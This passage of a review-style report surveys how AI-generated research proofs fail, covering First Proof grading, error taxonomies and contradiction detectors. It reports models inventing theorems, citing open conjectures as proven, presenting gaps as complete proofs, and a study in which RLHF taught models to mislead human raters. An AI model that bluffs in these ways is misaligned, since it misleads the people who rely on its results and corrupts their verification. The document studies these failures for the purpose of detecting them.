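In problem 4, the model attributed the invented theorem to a numbered proposition in a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Anyone could find the error by looking up the proposition. The citations in problem 3 hid a more serious fault. One of the two lemmas was slightly stronger than a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open, so the model had cited an unproved result as known. The UCLA harness relied on a similar lemma for the same problem, and the referees constructed a counterexample to that lemma.

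The error in problem 5 was relying on a cited result that was too weak. The problem is whether a certain randomly disturbed system can have more than one *invariant measure*, a distribution over its states that stays the same as time passes. Suppose one such measure exists and, from every starting point, the system spends its time only in regions to which this measure gives positive probability. Then a second, separate measure cannot exist. But if the system behaves this way only from almost every starting point, the exceptional points have probability zero under the first measure, and a second measure could be concentrated entirely on them. The cited result allowed such exceptions, so it did not rule out a second measure, which the proof had to do.

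This property was called the "key point" in the solution, which was presented as a complete and unconditional proof. The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. A reader would have to know the cited theorem well enough to notice that "everywhere" should have been "almost everywhere". ProofCouncil solved the same problem by proving the estimate its argument needed. Its method differed from the human solution, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

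The prompt given to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro may have contributed to the pattern. It required either complete proofs or careful citations for every intermediate statement and included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left the model little room to admit a gap. The organisers used the same prompt for all ten problems, so the test can't show how much the wording mattered.

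Harnesses built on the same model did sometimes flag gaps in their proofs. On problem 4, ProofCouncil clearly reported that it had not proved the main result. On problem 5, the UCLA harness listed several conditions, each of which would have settled the question, and reported that it had not proved any of them.

A proof can call a result "standard" without hiding a gap. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 9 also described some ingredients as standard, though they came from recent papers that it listed in its bibliography but didn't cite where it used them. This made the proof harder to check, but the results existed and applied, and the solution passed. Only a reader who knew the literature, or looked it up, could tell this use of "standard" from the empty one in problem 8.

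Internal contradictions are a much smaller part of the editors' summaries. Momus's answer to problem 9 opens with a statement that the solution is only partial, but much of the rest is written as if it were complete. One referee found that the description of the proof strategy in ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was misleading at best and possibly false. The solution still passed because no technical step relied on the description.

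Simple tests exposed a few faults. The first page of Momus's answer to problem 4 contains two inequalities about the sizes of a pair of boxes. A referee noticed that scaling every edge of both boxes by a factor c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. The referee could do this check without knowing the right answer. But to find most of the serious gaps in June, the referee had to know the statement of a theorem or how hard a step is.

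### October: a penalty for wrong answers

The June verdicts did not distinguish an honest failure from a bluff. On problem 4, the editors rejected both ProofCouncil's solution, which was openly partial but contained progress beyond the existing literature, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's, which deduced the theorem from another theorem it had made up. Under such grading, a system that can't solve a problem is graded no worse for pretending that it has.

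In the third batch, the organisers introduced negative scores to give systems a reason to give no answer instead of a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). Thirty reviewers graded the solutions at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, again without knowing which system had written each solution (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

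Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the correctness results for all five systems in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. A solution counted as correct if the referees' average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was at least 0.5. A problem without a submission scored zero. Several of these researchers had built the UCLA harness for the June batch, and they report the scores alongside results for their own new system. Their counts for ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and Humanize match the official announcement.

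| System | Main models | Submitted | Correct | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, called directly | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, abstained on problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. Abstaining could improve a system's expected score if wrong proofs were penalized. Suppose a correct proof scored 1, a wrong one −1, and no submission 0. If a system had a probability p of being right, its expected score from submitting would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should submit only if p is above one half. Without a penalty, it should submit whenever p is above zero.

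Siege submitted no solution to five problems, which saved the referees some work and may have spared them some bluffs. Two of the solutions it did submit fell below the threshold, compared with ten of Humanize's. If all five missing solutions would have been wrong, submitting them would have raised Siege's count of below-threshold solutions from two to seven. If some would have been right, Siege missed out on correct proofs by being cautious. Each of the five problems could be solved by at least one other system, but that doesn't show that Siege could have solved them.

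Siege's submissions were no more reliable than those of the strongest systems. Three of its five were correct (60%), compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for ProofCouncil, which answered every problem. With only five submissions, Siege's result would not be surprising for any true success rate between about 15% and 95% on the problems it chose to answer.

The other four systems faced the same penalty and submitted all ten solutions. This was the right choice for ProofCouncil, since nine of its ten solutions were correct, but Humanize did the same even though all of its proofs contained major errors. A penalty can help only if a system or its developers can estimate when a proof is likely to be wrong, and the system acts on that estimate.

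The comparison also doesn't show that the penalty caused Siege to hold back. Anthropic may have built it to withhold doubtful proofs under any scoring rule, and the organisers did not run it without the penalty. The five systems also differed in their models and budgets, and Jiang and colleagues note that only GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web. Testing the rule's effect would require running the same system on the same problems many times, with and without the penalty. The October results show that a system can hold back on half of a set of research problems, but they don't show that penalties make systems honest.

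Researchers often need a partial answer rather than no answer. ProofCouncil's rejected solution to problem 4 in June contained some of Guth's ideas and reduced the rest of the problem to one complicated inequality. The referees saw no reason to believe the inequality, but they could see exactly what was missing. A scoring rule that makes giving no answer the safe choice could discourage such partial work unless referees also give credit for an admitted gap.

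Correctness improved between the two batches. First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June, one more than in the editors' verdicts at the time. The batches had different problems, so the gain is only a rough measure of progress. The gain also depended on computing power. The ten solutions from GPT-6 Astra cost $36 in total, and those from ProofCouncil cost $1,888.

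The solutions remained hard to read. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct solutions had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate in seven out of ten solutions, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Poor writing makes it hard to tell a correct proof from a bluff. All three referees accepted the proof for problem 6 that the UCLA harness produced in June, but one warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

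### How often the referees disagreed

In June, Abouzaid and colleagues published the individual referee reports as well as the verdicts, and Jiang and colleagues transcribed each referee's recommendation. In their table, the referees agreed on the grade for 30 of the 39 solutions and split on the other nine, usually between neighbouring grades such as "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions".

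The referees split over whether a solution passed only once, on the UCLA harness's solution to problem 7. Two recommended minor revisions and the third recommended major ones. All three accepted the argument as correct, but they objected to its length, its misleading citations and its heavy use of the word "admissible", which it never defined.

The transcription isn't fully reliable. The editors' summaries describe the referees as unanimous on two of the nine solutions recorded as split, both to problem 1, which would leave seven splits. By either count, referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass.

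The editors had some discretion too. According to the table, the solutions to problem 7 from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus received the same three recommendations, one "essentially flawless" and two "minor revisions", but the editors gave ChatGPT's solution a higher grade. Both passed, so the difference matters little here, but it would be a problem for anyone who used the grades as exact labels to train or test a model judge.

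This agreement is high compared with the disputes over gaps that journal editors describe, but several features of the test made agreement easier. Many failures were obvious. Two solutions were attempts to prove the opposite of the true result, and nine of the 19 rejections came from Momus's corrupted run. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, although the organisers told them to make their own judgements.

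Several reports compare an AI solution with the human one, so at least some referees had a correct proof to consult. They knew whether the statement was true and which part was difficult. The referees of problem 3, for instance, knew that the human solution depended on a link to another famous conjecture, and they noticed at once which solutions had missed it. Readers of a proof of an open problem have no correct proof to consult, and they may end up as divided as the specialists over Mochizuki's proof.

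Agreement among referees also can't reveal an error they all missed. Expert annotators had passed some of the faulty competition solutions that Nie and colleagues later caught, and research proofs are longer and less familiar. The June referees wrote about 100 reports, most of them over two days. A few of the 17 passing solutions could contain unnoticed faults.

October's averages can also hide disagreement. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on a problem about geodesic boundaries. That score counts as correct, but at least one referee must have given the solution less than full marks. The pass alone doesn't show whether the referees disagreed about the solution's validity or all had the same small reservation.

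### When confident answers mislead people

First Proof recruited specialists for each problem. Most readers of a long AI answer know less about the subject and have less time. Two experiments from 2024 suggest how poorly such readers can do.

In *Can LLMs Replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) built SCiPS-QA, a set of 742 yes-or-no questions about difficult scientific concepts. They tested whether models answered correctly and consistently, and whether people could recognise wrong answers. The human evaluators mistook incorrect responses from GPT-4 Turbo for correct ones. The experiment shows that readers can find an explanation convincing even when its conclusion is false, but it can't show how often current systems are wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date.

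Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge solutions to programming tasks and answers to questions about long texts, then compared their verdicts with the known truth. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

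The researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone. If a rater can't find the flaw in an answer in the time available, that answer gets the same reward as a correct one, and training can reinforce whatever made it persuasive. The same could happen if developers rewarded research proofs based on a quick reading, because a hurried reader may accept a confident citation at the hard step.

That extension is a guess. The evaluators worked under time pressure on tasks with known answers, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026. The First Proof referees had more expertise, and they caught invented theorems and misused citations. But the project wasn't designed to measure how easily experts are misled. That would require giving specialists two versions of the same wrong proof, one with an obvious gap and one with the gap covered by a reassuring phrase, and counting how many accepted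 each.

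## Audits that sort the failures into kinds

A referee's report covers only one proof, so someone has to sort many faults into categories to learn which are common and which a program or a non-specialist could find. Researchers usually read a set of failed answers, group those that seem to fail in the same way, and define each group. They should then ask other people to label fresh answers using the same definitions and check whether the labels match. Without that check, a count of smuggled premises may only reflect one reader's idea of what counts as one.

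### Do people agree on the categories?

Few published schemes measure how well annotators agree. One early exception is *NaturalProver* (2022), in which several annotators marked errors in the same machine-written proofs. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.24. Annotators agreed somewhat better on broad types of error than on whether a proof was correct or useful.

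*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on textbook exercises in graph theory, the study of networks. Eleven exercises asked for a graduate-level proof, and three experienced university teachers graded every answer to these against a reference solution. They gave each imperfect answer one of four labels: an invented or misstated theorem, the right method carried out wrongly, an unsuitable method, or an argument that stops early. A fifth label, for refusals, went unused.

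Kappa between pairs of teachers ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, but this was agreement on whether a proof was right. For the labels describing what was wrong with a proof, Nader and colleagues report only that at least two teachers usually chose the same one. If three people picked among four labels at random, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time.

The teachers also disagreed with the model judge, GPT-4o. On an exercise about cycles of even length, the teachers' most common label was a misstated theorem, while GPT-4o's was an unsuitable method. Nader and colleagues say the most common label differed only on this exercise, but their paper describes another, about long paths, where the teachers' label was faulty execution and GPT-4o's was an early stop.

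In the scheme by Guo and colleagues, a model judge sorts failed proofs into ten defined categories and an "Others" group. People checked only whether the judge was right to pass or fail each proof, so it could do well on that check and still put most failed proofs in the wrong category.

### Four kinds of failure in the February proofs

In March 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues republished the February questions of First Proof with their solutions and their comments on each one. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read the comments on the AI proofs and distilled four kinds of failure from them:

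- *Citation fabrication* means inventing a paper, a theorem or an attribution. On question 5, in algebraic topology, several runs credited non-existent lemmas to real mathematicians, and at least one run seems to have made up an entire paper.
- *Premise smuggling*, as before, means passing off an essential but unsupported claim as background knowledge.
- *Silent reformulation* means solving an easier problem and presenting the result as a solution to the original. Question 3 asked for a Markov chain, a process that hops at random between states, that settles into a given distribution. The rules for hopping could not use the polynomials that define this distribution. The model used the Metropolis–Hastings method, which builds the rules from the target distribution itself and so breaks that condition.
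- A *local-to-global gap* arises when each local step is correct but the model never checks that the pieces fit together. Question 8 asked whether a certain kind of surface, made of flat faces in four-dimensional space, can always be smoothed in a particular way. The model correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, but it did not check that the smoothings were compatible where their regions overlapped.

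The answer to question 6 fitted none of these well. It stated a correct bound, then sketched a proof so vaguely that the question's author doubted it could work. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this *vague completion* and file it under the local-to-global gap. That is an odd place for it, because the gap concerns sound pieces that fail to fit together, and most of this proof was missing. Their scheme has no separate category for plain handwaving.

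### The false claim about the Φ⁴₃ measure

Their main example of premise smuggling comes from question 1, set by the mathematician Martin Hairer. It concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in a three-dimensional box. These fields are like random functions, but they are too rough to have a value at a single point, so mathematicians work with averages over small regions. The question is whether adding the same smooth function to every field gives a distribution *equivalent* to the original, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both.

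Coin tosses show how two similar distributions can fail this test. No finite number of tosses can distinguish with certainty between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. In an infinite sequence, however, the share of heads settles at 50% for the fair coin and 51% for the other. The probability that the share settles at 50% is therefore one for the fair coin and zero for the other. Mathematicians call two such distributions *mutually singular*. A random field also contains infinite detail, so a slight shift can have the same effect. The correct answer to question 1 is that the Φ⁴₃ measure and its shifted version are mutually singular.

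Banerjee and Bhattacharjee put the question to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered that the two are equivalent. In outline, one of its proofs ran as follows:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, a simpler random field.
2. Shifting the Gaussian free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent distribution.
3. So shifting the Φ⁴₃ measure also gives an equivalent distribution.

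Step 2 is a theorem, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is false in three dimensions. It appears in the model's answer as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", with no source or derivation. Hairer had already identified the same claim as the main error in the proofs he examined.

Checking the citations in this proof would not reveal the error, because the false step has no citation. A common proposal for preventing errors is retrieval, which gives a model a library of real papers to work from. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude more generally that retrieval may stop a model from inventing lemmas, but doesn't stop it from asserting something without looking it up.

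The model reached the same wrong answer in two further runs by different routes. In one, it cited "a standard result" to skip correction terms that change when the field is shifted. In the other, it expanded a power of the shifted field by ordinary algebra, although this field needs further corrections before such an expansion makes sense. A reader who asked three times and trusted the answer because it never changed would have been misled.

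### Searching for telltale phrases

The three runs are among eight proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated: three for question 1, two for question 2 and three for question 5. None was a correct solution. One of the researchers read all eight by hand and found at least one smuggled premise in each. The researchers then tested two tools.

The citation checker extracted 22 references and matched 16 to papers in an online archive. The other six needed checking by hand, and the researchers could not confirm that any was fabricated. The matching was loose, though. The tool accepted one genuine reference because it found a paper on gravitational waves by someone who shared a cited author's surname.

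The *premise audit* first uses a program to pick out every sentence containing a phrase such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "well-known" or "clearly". A small Gemini model then reads each sentence with about 300 characters of surrounding text. It should confirm a smuggled premise only if the claim is not elementary, the argument depends on it, and the visible text contains no proof or citation.

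The scan flagged six sentences. The judge confirmed five and crashed on the sixth because of a formatting error. All five were correct according to the reading by hand. Two came from the same proof, so the tool caught four of the eight flawed proofs.

In the four proofs it missed, no stock phrase marked the bad step. In question 1, the bad step was the expansion of a power. In question 2, the model applied a real theorem about certain integrals as though an extra factor in the integral made no difference, but the question was about that factor's effect. In two proofs for question 5, the model applied classical results in a more general setting where they may not hold. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think that a further pass to check whether each named theorem's conditions held in the proof would have caught three of the four. They did not build one, and it would require understanding the mathematics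 instead of matching phrases.

The perfect score on flags is no evidence that the judge can tell an unjustified premise from a harmless remark. All five sentences it ruled on contained a real fault, so a judge that answered "yes" to everything would have scored the same. The scan picked out only one harmless sentence, a "well-known" elementary fact, and the judge crashed on it. The recall figure is also very uncertain, since catching four out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

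The sample was also unrepresentative. The researchers chose three questions on which First Proof's comments already described invented citations or smuggled premises, so finding smuggled premises in all eight proofs can't show how common they are elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a mid-tier model, weaker than those First Proof had tested. One reader supplied the ground truth, and nobody checked whether a second would have agreed.

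Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that a larger model may cite a named result, and invent one if nothing fits, where a smaller one relies on confident phrasing. They admit that their choice of questions could explain the difference equally well. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed proofs from June fit the suggestion because they relied on citations at the hardest steps, but the prompt had asked for citations. The premise audit would be poorly suited to such proofs because its judge is instructed to clear any claim that carries a citation, so a false claim with an invented reference would pass.

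A judge given only 300 characters of a long answer can't check whether a claim was proved three pages earlier, so it may flag a legitimate reference to an established result.

### What three other audits found

An and colleagues identified seven failure modes while developing QED. Three concern the design of a proof-writing system, such as letting the model that wrote a proof check it in the same session. In the other four, the prover invents or misquotes sources, changes the problem, misallocates its effort or abandons its plans. Misallocated effort is the pattern the June referees complained about, where the hard parts are vague and the easy ones detailed.

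They give no counts for any mode, but a small experiment illustrates two of them. It used two probability problems that QED had solved, each requiring matching upper and lower bounds. GPT-5.5 Pro attempted each problem five times from a single prompt, and all ten attempts omitted essential steps. When the researchers removed QED's rule that the prover must mark its hardest steps and prove them in full, QED worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper bound.

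With the separate planning stage switched off, the prover abandoned its plans. It kept changing strategy when it met a difficult step, so it developed no approach in depth. Its manuscripts never exceeded 10 pages, while the proofs that experts eventually accepted ran to 20 and 15 pages. A reader who sees only the final draft may be unable to recognise this failure.

In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned theorems from recent papers into problems with computable answers, then read 100 failed answers from leading models of late 2025. They found 246 errors and sorted them into nine categories. *Stop-too-early* covers answers that complete the routine setup but give a vague summary in place of the key construction. Answers in a *redundancy loop* keep rewriting definitions or equivalent statements, so they grow longer without getting closer to a solution. *Inconsistency* covers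 internal contradictions, such as assuming that x is positive in one step and denying it in the next.

Missing specialist knowledge accounted for 18.3% of the errors, misunderstood concepts for 13.8%, and calculation mistakes for 10.6%. The other six categories, including the three described earlier, made up the remaining 57%.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used a separate model judge for each fault. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level problems with short answers, such as the largest constant for which an inequality holds. For each judge, the table below gives the average share of solutions it rejected, across models from 2025 and earlier, and the share of 80 development solutions on which it agreed with human labels.

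| Judge | What it looks for | Solutions failed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | Missing steps, unsupported claims, vague derivations | 85.0% | 96% |
| Toy case | A general conclusion drawn from a few numerical examples | 59.7% | 91% |
| Approximation | Rounding where the argument needs exact values | 26.9% | 96% |
| Calculation | Wrong arithmetic | 6.8% | 71% |

Of the schemes compared in detail here, only Sheng and colleagues' has a test for each category, although the tests measure agreement between a model and people, not agreement among people. Sheng and colleagues also tried a single judge that looked for all the faults at once, but its verdicts matched the human labels poorly. An and colleagues found that a verifier with too many things to check missed critical errors. The calculation figure is the least reliable of the four because the judge behind it failed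 6.8% of solutions but disagreed with people on 29% of the labelled ones.

Many solutions with these faults still ended in the right answer. Grok 3 mini gave the correct final answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6% of its solutions also passed all four step judges.

A solution can also avoid these faults without solving the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the approximation and calculation checks on every solution but found the right answer to only 5.5% of the problems. The likely reason is the default limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut off most of its answers before they reached a conclusion.

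The percentages from these audits can't be compared directly because the researchers counted different things. Sheng and colleagues reported the share of all solutions that failed each of four judges. Those rates add up to 178%, so the average solution failed nearly two judges. Ma and colleagues counted errors within failed answers. Calculation mistakes made up 10.6% of those errors, or 26 errors in 100 failed answers, so as many as 26% of the answers may have contained one. *Proof or Bluff?* recorded only the first fault graders found in each solution, most often flawed logic. This method would undercount any fault that tends to come late in a proof.

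### How the categories correspond

The next table matches categories across the four main schemes. The matches are approximate because each group of researchers drew its boundaries differently. The table leaves out the three QED modes about system design and EternalMath's *knowledge gap*, which describes a cause rather than a fault in the text.

| Fault | Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | An and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues | What a reader needs |
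|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | – | – | Inconsistency | – | The text |
| General claim from a few examples | – | – | Over-generalisation | Toy case | The text |
| Restatement without progress | – | – | Redundancy loop | – | The text |
| Wrong or rounded numbers | – | – | Calculation drift | Calculation, approximation | The text and a calculator |
| Easier problem solved instead | Silent reformulation | Problem modification | – | – | The original question, sometimes a specialist |
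| Invented or misquoted source | Citation fabrication | Citation hallucination | – | – | The source |
| Needed claim without support | Premise smuggling | Misallocated effort | Logical hallucination | Logical gap | A specialist |
| Real theorem outside its conditions | Premise smuggling | – | Logical hallucination | – | The theorem and a specialist |
| Vague summary at the hard step | Vague completion | Misallocated effort | Stop-too-early | Logical gap | A specialist |
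| Pieces that may not fit together | Local-to-global gap | – | – | – | A specialist |
| Exceptional cases ignored | – | – | Boundary neglect | – | A specialist |
| Misunderstood definition | – | – | Conceptual misstep | – | A specialist |
| Strategy abandoned midway | – | Unstable plans | – | – | Earlier drafts |

Only Ma and colleagues have a category for internal contradictions. The other schemes can't show that contradictions are rare, because they provide no separate count of them.

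The faults that readers can recognise from the text tend to be the simpler ones. Anyone can see when a claim about all positive numbers a, b and c rests on one example, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = 3. Restating the problem is a little harder to judge as a fault, because rewriting a problem in an equivalent form is sometimes the step that solves it.

Readers can often also spot a changed problem by comparing the question word for word with what the proof claims to establish, looking for added assumptions or a weaker conclusion. This would catch one failure on question 3, where some runs replaced the polynomials named in the question with a better-known kind, but it would catch the use of Metropolis–Hastings only if the reader knew how that method works.

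Checking outside sources can settle whether a quoted theorem exists. An and colleagues report that, without a separate checking step, a high percentage of citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 contained some error, but give no figure. Looking up a citation doesn't always give a clear result. One bibliography in the audit by Banerjee and Bhattacharjee listed a real paper but gave one author the wrong initials, which might have been a slip or a sign of invention. Even when a citation is accurate, the theorem may not apply.

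Most forms of handwaving need a specialist to detect them, because the text alone can't show whether a missing argument is routine. The logical-gap judge for IneqMath agreed with people 96% of the time, but it was judging olympiad inequalities, where the standard techniques are well known. That result is weak evidence that a similar judge would work on research proofs, and even weaker evidence that it would work in science or policy, where people may not agree on what counts as a complete argument.

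### Answers that fit two categories

Line 4 of the card-game answer merges the two halves without proving that they can be combined. This is premise smuggling. It is also a local-to-global gap, because the answer's arguments deal with each half separately.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's definitions overlap in their own examples. On question 2, a model relied on a "standard Howe-vector existence result" that has never held, according to the question's author. They classify this as citation fabrication, but the model apparently named no paper, so it fits premise smuggling just as well. The choice matters because someone who expects a fabricated citation will run a citation checker, which has no reference to look up in this case.

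A failed answer from EternalMath has two faults in one passage. The problem asked for the "energy" of a network, a number calculated from its pattern of connections. The network was built from all the orderings of n objects, with n = 181, and the correct energy is 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!. The model took the energy for n = 3, which is 4 × 2!, and assumed that the factor of 4 would stay the same for larger n, which gave 4 × 180!. The correct formula and the model's version both give 8 for n = 3, but for n = 5 they give 384 and 96. Ma and colleagues describe the reasoning both as over-generalisation, because it extends a pattern from one small case, and as logical hallucination, because it assumes a fixed ratio that doesn't exist.

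Forcing each answer into one category, as Nader and colleagues did, discards a correct description when two apply. It can also make graders appear to disagree about a proof when they have noticed the same faults but ranked them differently. Separate yes-or-no judgements, like those used for IneqMath, avoid this problem. They also let researchers test each category on its own and drop any that people can't apply consistently.

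Ma and colleagues allow several labels per answer and describe chains of errors. In the most frequent chain, the model lacks a specialised theorem and invents a plausible rule instead. In another, it restates the problem several times without progress, then ends with a vague summary. A reader can see the order of these faults but not what caused them. When the researchers gave models the relevant theorems and definitions from the source papers, accuracy improved only marginally. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, supplying it should have helped much more. The label "knowledge gap" is therefore a guess about the model, whereas another reader can check "asserts a rule without support" against the passage it describes.

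## Experiments on finding contradictions in long texts

Internal contradictions look like the easiest of the faults in those audits for a program to find, because both clashing statements are in the text. Researchers can also test such a program before anyone solves the open problem, by planting a contradiction in a text and checking whether the program finds it. The results range from complete failure to fairly good detection, partly because the tests differ in what they count as a contradiction.

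### How a detector works

A detector for long texts can work in five steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Replace pronouns and symbols with what they refer to.
3. Choose which claims to compare.
4. Decide whether the claims in each chosen pair can both be true.
5. Check whether the text later withdraws one of them.

The seven lines of the card-game answer contain ten claims. Line 5 has three: the inequality S(n) ≤ 2·S(n/2) + n, the bound S(n) ≤ C·n, and the equation C = log₂ n. Line 6 has two: that the argument proves the bound for every n, and that the answer is yes.

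When the program extracts a claim from the text, it has to keep the claim's conditions. Suppositions are the most dangerous to lose. A proof by contradiction contains conflicting statements on purpose, because it assumes the opposite of what it sets out to prove and then derives something impossible. If the program drops the words "suppose that", it will flag a sound proof as contradictory.

In the second step, "this takes at most 2·S(n/2) moves" becomes "putting both halves in order takes at most 2·S(n/2) moves". The symbol C is harder, because it means a fixed number in line 1 and log₂ n in line 5. If the program treats these as two quantities, C₁ and C₅, the contradiction disappears, since a fixed C₁ may exist even though the halving argument only gives C₅ = log₂ n. The mistake remains, but as a gap in line 6, where the claim that C₁ exists is based on a bound that involves only C₅.

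If the program treats every C as the same quantity, it finds the contradiction. That reading is natural here because line 5 repeats the inequality from line 1 without introducing a new symbol. But mathematicians reuse letters for unrelated quantities, and a program that always merges them will raise false alarms.

Ten claims make 45 pairs. After the program spells out "the answer is yes" as "a fixed C exists", five of the claims concern C, and those five make only ten pairs. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ConStory-Checker, a contradiction detector for fiction that narrows the search by topic instead. It uses separate prompts to extract passages about plot and time, characters, the rules of the fictional world, factual details, and style, then compares the extracted passages in pairs. Both shortcuts miss contradictions between claims that share no symbol or topic,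 and pairwise comparison can't find a contradiction that arises only from three claims together.

In the fourth step, two of the ten pairs are contradictory, because C = log₂ n conflicts with both line 1 and the "yes" in line 6. One mistake produces two reports, so the number of contradictions counted depends on whether the program merges them. For each contradiction, ConStory-Checker outputs quotes of the two passages, their positions and an explanation of the conflict, so a person can check the report without rereading the whole story.

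### When the text takes a statement back

The fifth step exempts open corrections. Wang and colleagues included this rule in the instructions for their model judge, and two newer benchmarks use versions of it. RankJudge (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test for model judges, lets an assistant change its position if it openly acknowledges what changed and why. AbductionBench (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) counts a contradiction in a model's reasoning only if the model never acknowledges or resolves it.

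Without the exemption, a model that admits a mistake would score worse than one that deletes both the admission and the evidence. But the exemption requires the program to decide what counts as a withdrawal. "Perhaps C depends on n after all" could be a withdrawal of line 1 or just a passing doubt.

When a claim is withdrawn, the program also has to check whether later lines are consistent with the withdrawal. In the card-game answer, an explicit correction after line 5 would resolve the contradiction between lines 1 and 5. But if line 6 still included the claim to have proved that the answer is yes, it would contradict the correction. A detector that stops after resolving the first contradiction will miss the second.

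An open correction doesn't make the final answer more likely to be right, either. Salimi and colleagues found that models backtracked more around the middle of wrong chains of reasoning than at the same point in correct ones. They suggest that revisiting earlier steps accompanied errors more often than it repaired them. The exemption for open corrections only concerns whether the text still asserts both statements.

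### The first experiments

Research on this problem in its current form began in 2023. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Niels Mündler and colleagues had a model write two sentences from the same context, then asked a model whether they conflicted. They found conflicts for 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote. Because the researchers specially requested the second sentence, this figure doesn't show how often an ordinary answer contradicts itself.

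To build the ContraDoc dataset, Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar planted contradictions in existing documents, which brought the task closer to reading a finished text. GPT-4 did best of the four models they tested but was still unreliable, especially when a contradiction depended on nuance or context.

SelfCheckGPT, by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, asks a model the same question several times and compares the answers. The answers should agree on facts the model has learned and differ where it is making something up. This measures how stable the model's claims are across answers, not whether a single answer is consistent. If every answer contained the same two contradictory statements, the comparison would find perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's repeated wrong answer about the Φ⁴₃ measure would also have passed.

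### Premises that cannot all be true

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested models on short logic puzzles that contain a contradiction. Each puzzle has five rules: if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F. It also states that A is true and C is false, and includes at least one irrelevant rule. The model has to say whether F is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The real puzzles use random names instead of letters.

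The rules imply that C is true, so the premises contradict each other, and the benchmark counts only "Indeterminate" as correct. Islam and colleagues put the contradiction at C so that a model has to work out two steps of the chain to find it and can't just match words in the question.

They tested sixteen models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Five small instruction-tuned models, which normally answer directly, got none of their 40 puzzles right. Two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, together got one right out of 640. The nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

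The instruction-tuned models may have noticed the contradiction despite the zeros. The prompt told them to rely only on the rules and to give one of the three words, but it didn't tell them to answer "Indeterminate" if the rules clashed. "True" was also a defensible answer, because contradictory premises imply every statement in ordinary logic.

A simpler explanation is that the models may just tend to answer "True". That was always the correct answer in the other two parts of the benchmark, which had no contradictions, and all seven instruction-tuned models scored 100% there on chains of 128 rules. A model that answered "True" to everything would get the same score on those chains and zero on the contradictory puzzles. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they would need balanced answers and different prompts to tell these explanations apart. Asking the models directly whether the rules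 are consistent would also help.

The reasoning models had an advantage beyond their training, since most of them could write up to 8,192 tokens, while the instruction-tuned models could write only 128. But a higher limit wasn't enough by itself, since a version of Gemma 4 12B scored only 7.5% with a limit of 6,144 tokens, while the smaller Gemma 4 E2B scored 67.5% with the same limit.

The position of the contradiction mattered for some models. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 18 of 20 puzzles right when the false statement came last and 11 of 20 when it came first. Three other small reasoning models also did better when it came last, but two of the larger ones did better when it came first. With 20 puzzles per position, some of these differences may be chance. A detector that extracts two claims can give them to the classifier side by side in both orders, which removes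 the effect of position for any pair it selects.

### Shifted qualifiers in conversations

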